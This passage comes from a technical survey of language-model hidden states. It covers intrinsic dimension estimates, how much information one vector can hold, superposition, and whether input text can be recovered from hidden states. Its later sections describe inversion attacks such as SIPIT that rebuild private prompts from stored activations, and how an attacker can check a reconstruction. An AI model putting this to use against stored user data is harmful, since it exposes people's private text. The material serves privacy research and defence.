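Users of the estimators can reply that they don't need the limit of infinitely small balls, because dimension depends on scale, as in the example of the woolen thread. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) proposes an automatic way to choose the range of scales in which an estimate is meaningful. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) gives an example of a noisy two-dimensional cloud whose estimated dimension is about 2.85 when the distance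 between neighbors is similar to the size of the noise, and about 2 at larger distances.

At a fixed scale, the estimate can rise even when the theorem applies. For example, 100 points spread along a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide are about 0.01 apart, so the strip looks like a line. If a layer stretches the strip to a width of 1, it looks like a sheet. The true dimension is 2 throughout and the stretching is Lipschitz, but the estimate rises from about 1 to about 2. That rise is informative because a direction that was negligible before the layer now matters.

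If the estimate depends on which points are neighbors, it also depends on which texts the researcher chose. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured this effect in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states at nouns had a higher dimension than those at prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

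To find out why, they built eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each passage cut off at a noun. One set used the same noun every time, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the rest fell in between. Hidden states for the same noun tend to cluster together. GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbors, so the result depends on whether those neighbors fall inside the cluster. Let *k* be the rank of the farther neighbor, *k*/2 the rank of the nearer one, and *m* the number of times each noun occurs:

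- If *k* is less than *m*, both neighbors can be other occurrences of the same noun. The estimate describes how the vectors for one word vary with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime.
- If *k*/2 is at least *m*, both neighbors must be different nouns, and the estimate describes how words are arranged relative to one another. This is the global regime.
- In between, the estimate mixes the two.

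The switch therefore begins when *m* = *k*. In a set of *N* passages, that happens at *N*/*k* different nouns, or about 78 for *k* = 128. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it correctly predicted the switch in all eight models tested. Adding nouns lowered the estimate in the local regime and raised it, up to a ceiling, in the global regime.

This explains the reversal. The comparison of nouns and prepositions used *k* = 128. In the unmatched sample, each preposition occurred about 230 times on average and each noun about 4 times, so the two estimates came from different regimes and measured different things. The same problem probably affects comparisons between studies. Prompts that all end in the same word belong to the local regime, while ordinary passages end in a mix of common words, which have many close neighbors of their own, and rare ones.

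The hump in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, which is good evidence that it reflects how the model organizes its hidden states. Some sets also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, but only at the switch between regimes. There, clusters of the same noun loosened, and in the most varied sets the share of same-noun neighbors fell from nearly 100% to 20–40%. Osman and colleagues call this second peak an artifact. Nobody has tested whether the smaller late rise that Cheng and colleagues found has the same cause.

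Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, reduced the dependence on the sample by measuring every text against the same 15,000 reference passages. Their main estimator uses the angles and volumes of shapes formed by neighboring points rather than ratios of distances. The average dimension still rose from early to middle layers in all three models. The estimates also varied consistently with the text: features such as its share of nouns and pronouns accounted for 44% to 55% of the variation at the middle layer. Texts heavy in common nouns tended to have lower estimates, and those with more pronouns often had higher ones. But each estimate used 1,000 neighbors, a fifteenth of the reference set, and Domenichelli and colleagues caution that an estimate can be stable without being local.

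### Linear dimension and the choice of coordinates

Linear measures do not depend on a limit of shrinking balls, but they have other problems. Rotating the hidden states along with the weights leaves a model's behavior unchanged, so a sound measure should give the same result before and after. The participation ratio and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance both do, because rotation preserves the variances along the principal components. Nearest-neighbor estimates also stay the same, because rotation preserves distances.

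Karasan shows that parallel analysis, a common method for choosing the number of components, fails. The method shuffles the values within each coordinate, which breaks the correlations between coordinates, and keeps only the components with more variance than those in the shuffled data. The shuffled data depend on the variance of each coordinate, and rotation changes those variances. In one experiment, rotation changed the number of components kept for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although it left the variances along the principal components unchanged.

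### Small samples lower the participation ratio

A sample of 100 texts can't reveal 300 directions. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for how far this lowers the participation ratio, assuming centered data and vectors of similar length. When researchers have every coordinate, as they do with a language model, it reduces to

1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/*P*

where *P* is the number of texts. If the true value is 300, then 100 texts give about 75, 1,000 give 231 and 10,000 give 291. For the participation ratio of 398 that the earlier single-layer study measured on more than 16,000 vectors, the rule implies a true value of about 408, so sampling bias is minor there, at least if the vectors are close to independent.

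The bias comes from comparing texts with themselves. One can calculate the denominator of the participation ratio by averaging the squared inner products of all pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. A vector's product with itself is its squared length, which is usually much larger than its product with another vector. In a small sample, these self-pairs make up a large share of the average, so the denominator is too big and the ratio too small. Chun and colleagues leave out the self-pairs and treat the numerator in a similar way. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

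They tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token of each sentence. As they removed sentences, the corrected estimate at the last layer stayed nearly constant, while the uncorrected one fell. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimates were far too low at every layer but still followed the same overall pattern across layers, including a rise toward the middle.

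### Outliers can hide every other direction

Many models have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually including the first. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) points out that if a single coordinate holds nearly all the energy (the sum of squared values), the participation ratio falls to 1 regardless of width.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who wrote the single-layer study) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and a width of 1,024. It measures effective rank, which, like the participation ratio, equals the number of directions when they all have equal variance. Wang computed it on the original vectors and again after rescaling them all to the same length.

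| Layer | Vectors | Share of variance in the largest direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Original | 99.5% | 1.06 |
| 14 | Rescaled | 5.8% | 309 |
| Last | Original | 13.4% | 193 |
| Last | Rescaled | 13.1% | 192 |

With the original vectors, the middle layer appears to have almost no dimensions and the last layer many, but after rescaling, the middle layer has more than the last. A study that doesn't mention whether it rescaled its vectors could report either result.

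One token can be enough to cause this collapse into one direction. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the share of the vectors' total squared length that falls along the dominant direction. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if the first vector is 100 times as long as the others, the bound is about 91%. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds at the first token. The first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the collapse did not occur.

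The problem is most serious for point clouds that include every token of a text. Studies that keep only the last token of each prompt leave out the first token, and nearest-neighbor estimates that average over points are less affected because one extreme point contributes only one term to the average. The severity also varies across models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single coordinate held between 1% and 17% of the variance, with an average of about 9%.

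Even without such distortion, a linear dimension doesn't measure how good a model's hidden states are. When Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples, its loss on other text was 75% higher than after normal fine-tuning. Its effective rank at the last layer, measured on rescaled vectors, was also higher, at 329 compared with 175.

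## How many bits can one hidden state hold?

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold at most 65,536 bits. Researchers have stored about 5,000 bits in an input vector of that size and had the model reproduce them. An ordinary hidden state after a short text carries far less, because it can't contain more information than the text.

### Two ceilings

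The first ceiling is storage. Llama-3.1-8B normally uses 16 bits per number, and 4,096 × 16 = 65,536. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which studies vectors as messages between programs, has a more general formula for the capacity of one vector:

capacity = *d*(eff) × log₂ *B*

The number of bits is *d*(eff) × log₂ *B*, where *d*(eff) is the effective number of coordinates and *B* is the number of levels a reader can distinguish on each. With 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 levels, this gives the storage ceiling of 65,536 bits. With 1,000 coordinates and 16 levels, it gives 4,000 bits.

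The input text sets the second ceiling. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same hidden state, so the state can't carry more bits than the text up to that point. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, so ten tokens carry at most about 170. Reaching the storage ceiling would take about 3,860 tokens, each drawn at random with equal probability.

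Real text is more predictable, which lowers the source ceiling further. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) measured the surprisal of book passages under SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, and found an average of 3.6 bits per token over 1,024 tokens. Average surprisal is never lower than the entropy of the text, so a hidden state at the end of such a passage carries at most about 3,700 bits about the passage on average. At that rate, the storage ceiling would become the tighter limit only after some 18,000 tokens.

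### Writing a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a single vector can hold. They froze a language model and placed one trainable vector at the start of its input, where the embedding of a first token would normally go. They then adjusted the vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to make the model predict every token of a chosen text. They trained a separate vector for each text, which took 10 to 20 minutes for a long text on the largest models.

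They used three kinds of text: books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (to rule out memorization from training), and random sequences from a list of 100,000 words. They also used three measures:

- **Decoding capacity** is the length of the longest text for which the model predicts more than 99% of tokens correctly. For each prediction, the model sees the correct preceding tokens.
- **Token gain** is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it. If the text contains "once upon a time", the model would probably have guessed "time" anyway, so that token doesn't count.
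- **Information gain** is the drop in the model's total cross-entropy on the text, in bits, when it has the vector.

The table gives some of their results. The last column is the information gain on books divided by the width. Mamba is not a transformer, but the method works on it too.

| Model | Width | Decoding capacity, books (tokens) | Decoding capacity, random words (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) | Bits per coordinate |
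|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 1.19 |

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce about twice as many tokens of a book as of random words from a single vector, but the information gain was nearly the same. Fan fiction gave almost the same results as books, with a decoding capacity of 1,568 tokens and a gain of 4,769 bits. Kuratov and colleagues found that each model has a threshold measured in bits rather than tokens. If the total cross-entropy of a text is below the threshold, the vector can make the model reproduce the text perfectly. Above it, the vector lowers the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. The Pythia models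 fit this pattern less well, because their gains were noticeably higher on random words.

Tarasov and colleagues found further support for this by adding texts to a vector one token at a time. In four models, more surprising tokens tended to take more optimization steps to add, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59.

Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for one vector.

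### About 7% of the storage ceiling

For Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 4,866 bits is 7.4% of the storage ceiling. Kuratov and colleagues' poster for the same study gives a higher range, "only 10–30% of theoretical capacity", because it is measured in tokens instead of bits. The vector let the 8B model predict 1,094 more tokens of a book, which is 28% of the 3,860 that could theoretically fit. But that maximum is based on 17 bits per token, and the gain was only about 4.4 bits for each extra token predicted, so the share in bits is the better measure.

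These percentages would be too low if the reported gains were in nats, the natural-logarithm unit that training software usually uses, because one nat is 1.44 bits. The paper defines the gains in bits, but the random-word results fit either unit. A word drawn at random from 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, and the 8B model's gain on random words was 7.3 units per extra token. That implies about 2.3 tokens per word if the unit is bits and 1.6 if it is nats, both of which are plausible.

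Tarasov and colleagues provide a better check, since they repeated the experiment on the same model and book collection using base-2 logarithms. They got gains of about 4,400 to 5,700 bits, depending on the method, for texts averaging 1,400 to 1,900 tokens. If the figure of 4,866 were in nats, it would be about 7,020 bits, well above that range, so it is almost certainly in bits.

The 1,568-fold compression refers to the number of vectors the model has to process. It doesn't save any disk space. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the plain text of 1,568 tokens takes about 0.8 times as much space as the vector that encodes it. By contrast, a conventional compressor guided by Pythia-160M's predictions shrinks book text almost sevenfold.

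### Better searches and better readers find more

A vector can reach 99% accuracy without the model being able to write out the text from it. When Tarasov and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B generate text freely from vectors with about 99% accuracy, almost none of the output matched the original text. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model continued with a different text.

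Progressive cramming starts with the first token of a text and adds each new token only after the model can reproduce all the previous ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average of 1,438 tokens, or 4,391 bits, and the model could generate all the tokens without help. This stricter test lowered the estimate only slightly.

The search method had a larger effect. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vector to a 256-dimensional subspace and optimized the two together, the average for SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 tokens to 957, and the information gain rose from 1,208 bits to 3,271. The model and the width were the same, so the lower result must have reflected a limit of the search. Their highest average for Llama-3.1-8B was 5,694 bits, or 1.39 per coordinate, and a better optimizer might find more.

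The result also depends on how much of the model reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly and measured again. One layer could reproduce 97 tokens, two layers 184, four layers 400 and the full model 1,438. The vector had 4,096 coordinates every time. These figures are therefore closer to a measure of usable information, which depends on the layers that read the vector, than to a fixed property of the vector.

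In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets got frozen models to produce hundreds of correct tokens from two learned vectors in a single parallel pass, rather than one token at a time.

### Why so far below the ceiling?

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, approach the limit from above. Suppose that every coordinate of an input vector lies between −*r* and *r*, and that the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. The input space then divides into small cubes, and any two inputs in the same cube produce the same output. With *m* vectors of width *d*, the number of different texts the model can generate is therefore at most

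(1 + 2*r*/ε)^(*dm*)

Each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary, while the number of cubes stays the same. Beyond some length, the share of texts that the model can reach falls exponentially.

To test this, they trained one to five vectors per text and counted an attempt as a success only if the model generated the entire text exactly. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then fell sharply. For Pythia-1B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded rose by about 137 tokens per added vector, according to slides by Meyer and colleagues.

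Across seven models, the theoretical bound on this increase was 8 to 20 times the measured value for book text. Accounting for the region that hidden states occupy, and for some tokens being easier to produce than others, reduced the ratio to between 5 and 11. The shape of the region makes little difference because capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of levels. A coordinate that uses only an eighth of its range loses just three of its 16 bits.

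A more likely reason for the gap is that many different vectors produce the same text, which leaves fewer vectors for other texts. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for each 64-token passage in a set, starting from different random values. Vectors for the same passage were often about as far apart as vectors for different passages.

The vectors for one passage don't form a connected region that would be easy to find, either. Points on the straight line between two such vectors gave errors in every case Kuratov and colleagues examined. *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, tried to train a network to produce such vectors directly from text and succeeded only on a small set. Small changes to a vector often made the model produce a completely different text.

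### What the experiments say about ordinary hidden states

These experiments show that a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold about 5,000 bits in a form that a frozen model can read, which is a lower bound on its capacity. But they optimized the vector over thousands of steps to make the text recoverable, whereas a model processing ordinary text computes its hidden states in a single pass. The model can also use all of its layers to decode a trained input vector, but only the later layers to decode a hidden state at layer 20. Measuring how much text can be recovered from ordinary hidden states requires different experiments.

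The trained vectors also interfere with the model's normal work. Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 62% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. When Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector to encode each passage and placed it before that passage, the score fell to 41%, even though the vector should have given the model no new information. On MMLU, a broad exam that required the models to write out an answer, accuracy dropped almost to zero, though a random vector in the same place did little harm.

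They then blocked attention to the vector, layer by layer. Blocking it in only the first several layers returned the HellaSwag score to normal but made the model increasingly unable to reproduce the text. They conclude that the vector steers the model toward the right tokens without encoding the text in a form the model can use flexibly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) similarly reports that, without fine-tuning, a model could reproduce a stored sentence but not use it for any other task.

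### More features than coordinates

A common hypothesis is that ordinary hidden states represent features, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural", as directions. If these directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a vector of 4,096 numbers could represent only 4,096 features. Superposition allows more by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

A wide space contains a huge number of such directions. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity (0 if they are perpendicular) has a typical size of 1/√*d*, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096. The chance that it exceeds some limit *c* in size is at most 2e^(−*dc*²/2). Since *N* directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, a set in which no pair exceeds the limit must exist as long as

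*N* < e^(*dc*²/4)

In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.15 allows about 10 billion.

By the closely related Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a set of points can be projected into far fewer dimensions with little change in the distances between them. *Representational Capacity* (2026) uses the lemma to explain why randomly initialized token embeddings are nearly perpendicular, and finds that training largely preserves this. Because features share the residual stream with the embeddings, the paper hypothesizes that they have a similar geometry, though models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding may be exceptions.

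Superposition causes features to interfere with each other. To read a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction. If the feature is active with strength 1, it contributes 1 to the result. Every other active feature adds an error equal to its own strength times the cosine between the two directions. For *k* active features of strength 1 in random directions, these errors partly cancel, and their typical total is √(*k*/*d*).

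Suppose there are 100,000 features and the reader treats any result above 0.5 as active. With 50 active features, the typical error is 0.11, and the reader will wrongly detect about 0.3 features per hidden state. With 500, the typical error is 0.35, and the reader will wrongly detect about 7,600. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. A trained model might tolerate somewhat more active features by giving the most nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together.

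Superposition increases the number of features much more than the number of bits. Listing 50 active features out of 100,000 takes 50 × 16.6 = 830 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂ 50! = 214 bits. Specifying which features are active therefore takes about 616 bits, not counting their strengths. With only 4,096 features to choose from, it would take 385 bits, so having 24 times as many features adds only 60% to the number of bits.

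The 616-bit figure also assumes that every combination of 50 features is equally likely. After ten tokens, the source ceiling is 170 bits, so most combinations can't occur, and the active features must depend strongly on one another.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break hidden states down into features. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate the original hidden state. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping the number of active features small.

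*Interpretability as Compression* treats the autoencoder as a code for sending hidden states to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to specify which features are active and how strong each one is. If *k* features are active out of *D*, and each strength takes *b* bits, the message needs at most

*k* × (*b* + log₂ *D*) bits

Its example is an autoencoder for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768. The dictionary has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active per token on average. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so a token takes 65 × (14.6 + 7), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits, but this comparison favors the autoencoder because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variance.

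The post also considers a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so only one feature is active at a time. It gives the code length as 13,993 bits per token, which appears to be an error. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so identifying one text takes 128 × 15.6 = 1,999 bits. Adding the formula's 7 bits for the feature's strength makes 2,006, but the post seems to have multiplied by 7 instead. With the correct figure, the autoencoder's code is 30% shorter than this extreme case, rather than 90%.

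The source ceiling at the end of a 128-token text is also 1,999 bits. It is lower at earlier positions, and below 1,405 bits for the first 89 tokens. At those 89 positions, sending the text so far would take fewer bits than sending the autoencoder's description of one hidden state, and the receiver could compute that state exactly from the text. The description length is therefore a loose upper bound on the information content. Part of the excess comes from listing the features in order, which wastes about 300 bits. The formula also ignores that some features are much more common than others and that many occur together.

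The description length is mainly a way to choose between autoencoders. A small dictionary needs many active features per token, while a large one needs more bits to identify each feature. *Interpretability as Compression* recommends the autoencoder with the shortest description among those with an acceptable error. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions came from features that looked like fairly long line segments. Larger dictionaries produced features close to whole digits, and smaller ones produced fragments.

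A nonlinear code could be even shorter, but researchers could no longer interpret each feature separately. A short description is useful to them only if they can understand its parts.

### How many bits per coordinate matter

The storage ceiling counts all 16 bits of every coordinate, but models don't need values that precise. Meyer and colleagues note that developers often train transformers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits of precision, compared with 11 in the standard half-precision format. Bfloat16 uses the remaining bits for the sign and a wider range of sizes. Neighboring values in bfloat16 can differ by nearly 1%, and models work well despite the rounding.

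Developers also commonly round the inputs to a model's matrix multiplications to 8 bits, with little loss of accuracy. At 8 bits per coordinate, the storage ceiling would be 32,768 bits. But these models usually keep the residual stream itself at higher precision, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that 8 bits are enough everywhere.

The massive activations described earlier make rounding harder. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 8 apart, and a coordinate with a value of 1 rounds to zero. Rotating the vector and the weights together before rounding can spread the large value over many coordinates.

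Information theory gives the number of bits needed for a given error. If a coordinate follows a normal distribution, and the error may have at most a fraction *q* of its variance, the minimum is

½ log₂(1/*q*) bits

A normally distributed coordinate takes 1.9 bits to encode with an error of 7%, 3.3 bits with 1% and 5 bits with 0.1%. Among distributions with the same variance, the normal one needs the most bits, so an ideal code for GPT-2's 768 coordinates would need at most about 1,470 bits at an error of 7%. The sparse autoencoder uses nearly as many, 1,405 bits, at the same error. Most of the apparent saving from 6,144 bits therefore comes from accepting a larger error rather than from sparsity.

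An error that is small as a share of variance can still change the model's predictions if it falls along a direction that later layers rely on. *Interpretability as Compression* therefore allows a different test, which is to put the approximate hidden state back into the model and measure the increase in cross-entropy. Lowering the precision until the increase becomes unacceptable measures how many bits the model needs to keep its predictions on a given set of texts, which may be fewer than the bits its hidden states carry about those texts.

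## What can be recovered from a hidden state about past and future text?

In theory, the hidden state at the last token of a text determines every token before it. In practice, researchers can exactly reconstruct short texts if they have the hidden states at every position, but they recover far less from a single hidden state. Hidden states also contain some information about tokens the model has not yet written, mostly the next two or three.

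Discussions of past text often mix up three claims:

- Different texts give different hidden states.
- Someone who has the hidden states can find the text in a reasonable time.
- The difference between two texts' hidden states is large enough to survive rounding and noise.

The claims are separate. For the intercepted cipher described earlier, for example, the first would hold but the second would fail.

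### Why two texts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, no two texts give a transformer the same final-layer vector at the last token. Mathematicians call such a map injective. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many texts.
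- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Softmax, layer normalization and common smooth activation functions such as GELU all qualify.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one, and training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two different texts, let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has weights θ. Because *h* is analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. So if one choice of weights separates the texts, almost every choice does. Such a choice exists if the last tokens differ, because the model can pass the last token's embedding through to the end. If the texts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position.

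The set of weights that give these two texts the same hidden state therefore has zero volume, and a random draw lands in it with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the probability that at least one pair shares a hidden state is also zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't reduce its volume to zero.

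One can still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover models that use ReLU, an activation function common in older networks. It relies on analytic functions, and no analytic function can return zero for every negative input but not for positive ones, as ReLU does. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to intermediate layers and to optimizers such as Adam, but doesn't formally cover ReLU, clipping or low-precision training.

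The theorem also treats coordinates as real numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer stores each vector in a limited number of bits, so some texts of 4,000 tokens must share a vector in Llama-3.1-8B, though nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish.

### Looking for collisions

To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all, in models including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. No two vectors were within 0.000001 of each other, the threshold for a collision, at any layer. In Llama, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

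They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the resulting vectors for each prompt. For Gemma 3 1B, that made about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. But the texts in each pair differ only in the last token, whose embedding is already present at the position they measured. Two long texts that differ in one early word would be a harder test, and a random sample of prompts contains few such pairs.

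Von Strauss tested how well the differences survive rounding, using up to 100,000 texts and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. No vectors collided at the models' normal precision or after rounding to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, a modest number collided, mostly in the deepest layers. A vector of width 4,096 still has 16,384 bits at that precision, far more than the 17 needed to tell 100,000 texts apart. The collisions must therefore come from vectors so close together that every coordinate rounds to the same level. Among the hardest pairs to separate, the distance per differing token tended to shrink as texts grew longer.

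Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the model's weights, not its hidden states. Rounding the weights creates a slightly different model, whose hidden states can be just as distinct.

If no two texts produce the same vector at a given layer, the vector contains all the information in the text. Its mutual information with the input would therefore be the same at every layer where this holds.

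### Reconstructing a text from all its hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Because attention is causal, it can work through the text one token at a time:

1. Choose a candidate for the first token and run it through the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Compare the resulting vector with the observed one at position 1.
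3. If they match within a small tolerance, accept the token. Otherwise, try another.
4. Keep the accepted token as the start of the text and repeat the process at position 2, and so on to the end.

SIPIT uses gradients to find which change in a candidate token's embedding would bring its hidden state closer to the observed one, so it doesn't have to try tokens in random order.

For the five tokens of "She poured milk into her", the algorithm needs at most 5 × 128,256 trials, or about 641,000. Someone with only the vector at "her" could not check the first token separately from the others, and trying every five-token text would take up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues state that the text can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

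On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Random search also succeeded but took over an hour per prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens, trying an average of about 270 candidates per token, or 0.21% of the vocabulary.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using the final-layer vectors at all positions. Where SIPIT checks an actual token at every step, this method adjusts an embedding that doesn't have to match any token until the model's output is close to the observed vector, then looks for the nearest tokens that fit. With 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token web passages exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT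 recovered all 100 passages in the comparison of the two methods and was at least 27 times faster.

The search failed mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie in a crowded region, so a small error leads the search to pick a neighboring token instead. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, which is bad for privacy because they are often the sensitive part of a text.

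An attacker using this method could also tell whether the recovered text was right without seeing the original. When every token is correct, the model reproduces the observed vectors almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the total error jumps, and by the end of the passage it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems that store or transmit hidden states should have the same data-protection obligations as systems that handle the text. The experiments support this most clearly for systems that store the vectors for every position.

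### One vector instead of all of them

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) compares reconstructing text from one vector per token with reconstructing it from a single vector, using GPT-2 Small. A network that received the layer 6 vector for each token of a 32-token passage reproduced 94% of 500 test passages exactly. Another network, trained on 500,000 examples, received only a single vector. It reproduced no passage exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right.

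A single vector may still contain all of the information about a text, even if the decoders tried so far can use little of it. The network may have been too small, or may have needed more training. Bell describes SIPIT as reconstructing a text from the last token's vector, but the algorithm needs the vectors at all positions.

Picking a text from a list is much easier than reconstructing it. Choosing among 50,000 candidates takes about 16 bits of information, while specifying 32 arbitrary GPT-2 tokens takes about 500. Someone who has the model can compute the vector for each candidate and see which is closest to the hidden state. Bell tried to prevent this by adding random noise to the hidden state, testing 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise level and noise shape. No combination both preserved the model's original top prediction at least half the time and kept the best attacker from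 picking the right text more than half the time.

### Recovery through noise

SIPIT still recovers the right tokens if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would give there. An error that small can't move a vector closer to the wrong candidate. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a trained network can sometimes tolerate much more error.

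When Bell added equal noise to every coordinate, the network given all positions still recovered 95.3% of the tokens, but only 22.6% of passages exactly. These figures are consistent, because a 4.7% chance of error on each of 32 tokens would leave about 21% of passages without a mistake. Token accuracy fell to 1.1% when the noise was larger in coordinates with less effect on the model's predictions, so recovery depends on how the noise is distributed across coordinates as well as on its size.

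Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured how far hidden states could be moved from their original values before the text could no longer be recovered. They added noise to the hidden states of 64 web texts and used gradient descent to find inputs whose hidden states matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, recovery was nearly perfect even when the correlation between the original and noisy hidden states was only 0.3.

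At that correlation, the noise has about ten times the variance of the signal. Recovery is possible because each vector has far more coordinates than it needs to identify one token. Through noise of this kind, a vector of width *d* can carry at most

½ *d* log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits

BERT's width is 768, so the limit is about 52 bits per vector, while identifying one of its 30,522 tokens takes about 15 bits. The limit falls to 23 bits at a correlation of 0.2 and to under 6 at 0.1, which is too few to recover arbitrary tokens exactly. Real hidden states are not an ideal code, so recovery fails even when the limit is high enough to identify a token. In one example passage, at a correlation of 0.2, 57% of tokens were recovered incorrectly at the lowest layer tested, and almost all were at higher layers.

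The formula also suggests that wider models should tolerate more noise. Onoo and colleagues found this pattern in most layers of image models, but found no clear relationship with width in language models. GPT-2 Small was much less robust than BERT, although the two have the same width. Massive activations are one possible reason. Onoo and colleagues scaled the noise to the overall variance, so if a few huge coordinates account for most of that variance, the noise would be much larger than the signal in the other coordinates. They did not test this explanation, and they describe the differences between models as an open question.

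### What hidden states reveal about upcoming tokens

If the last hidden state determines the past text, it contains exactly as much information about the future as the past text does. Experiments on future tokens therefore measure how much of that information is usable, and in what form.

The early result is *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". Pal and colleagues asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York", and tried several ways to extract it:

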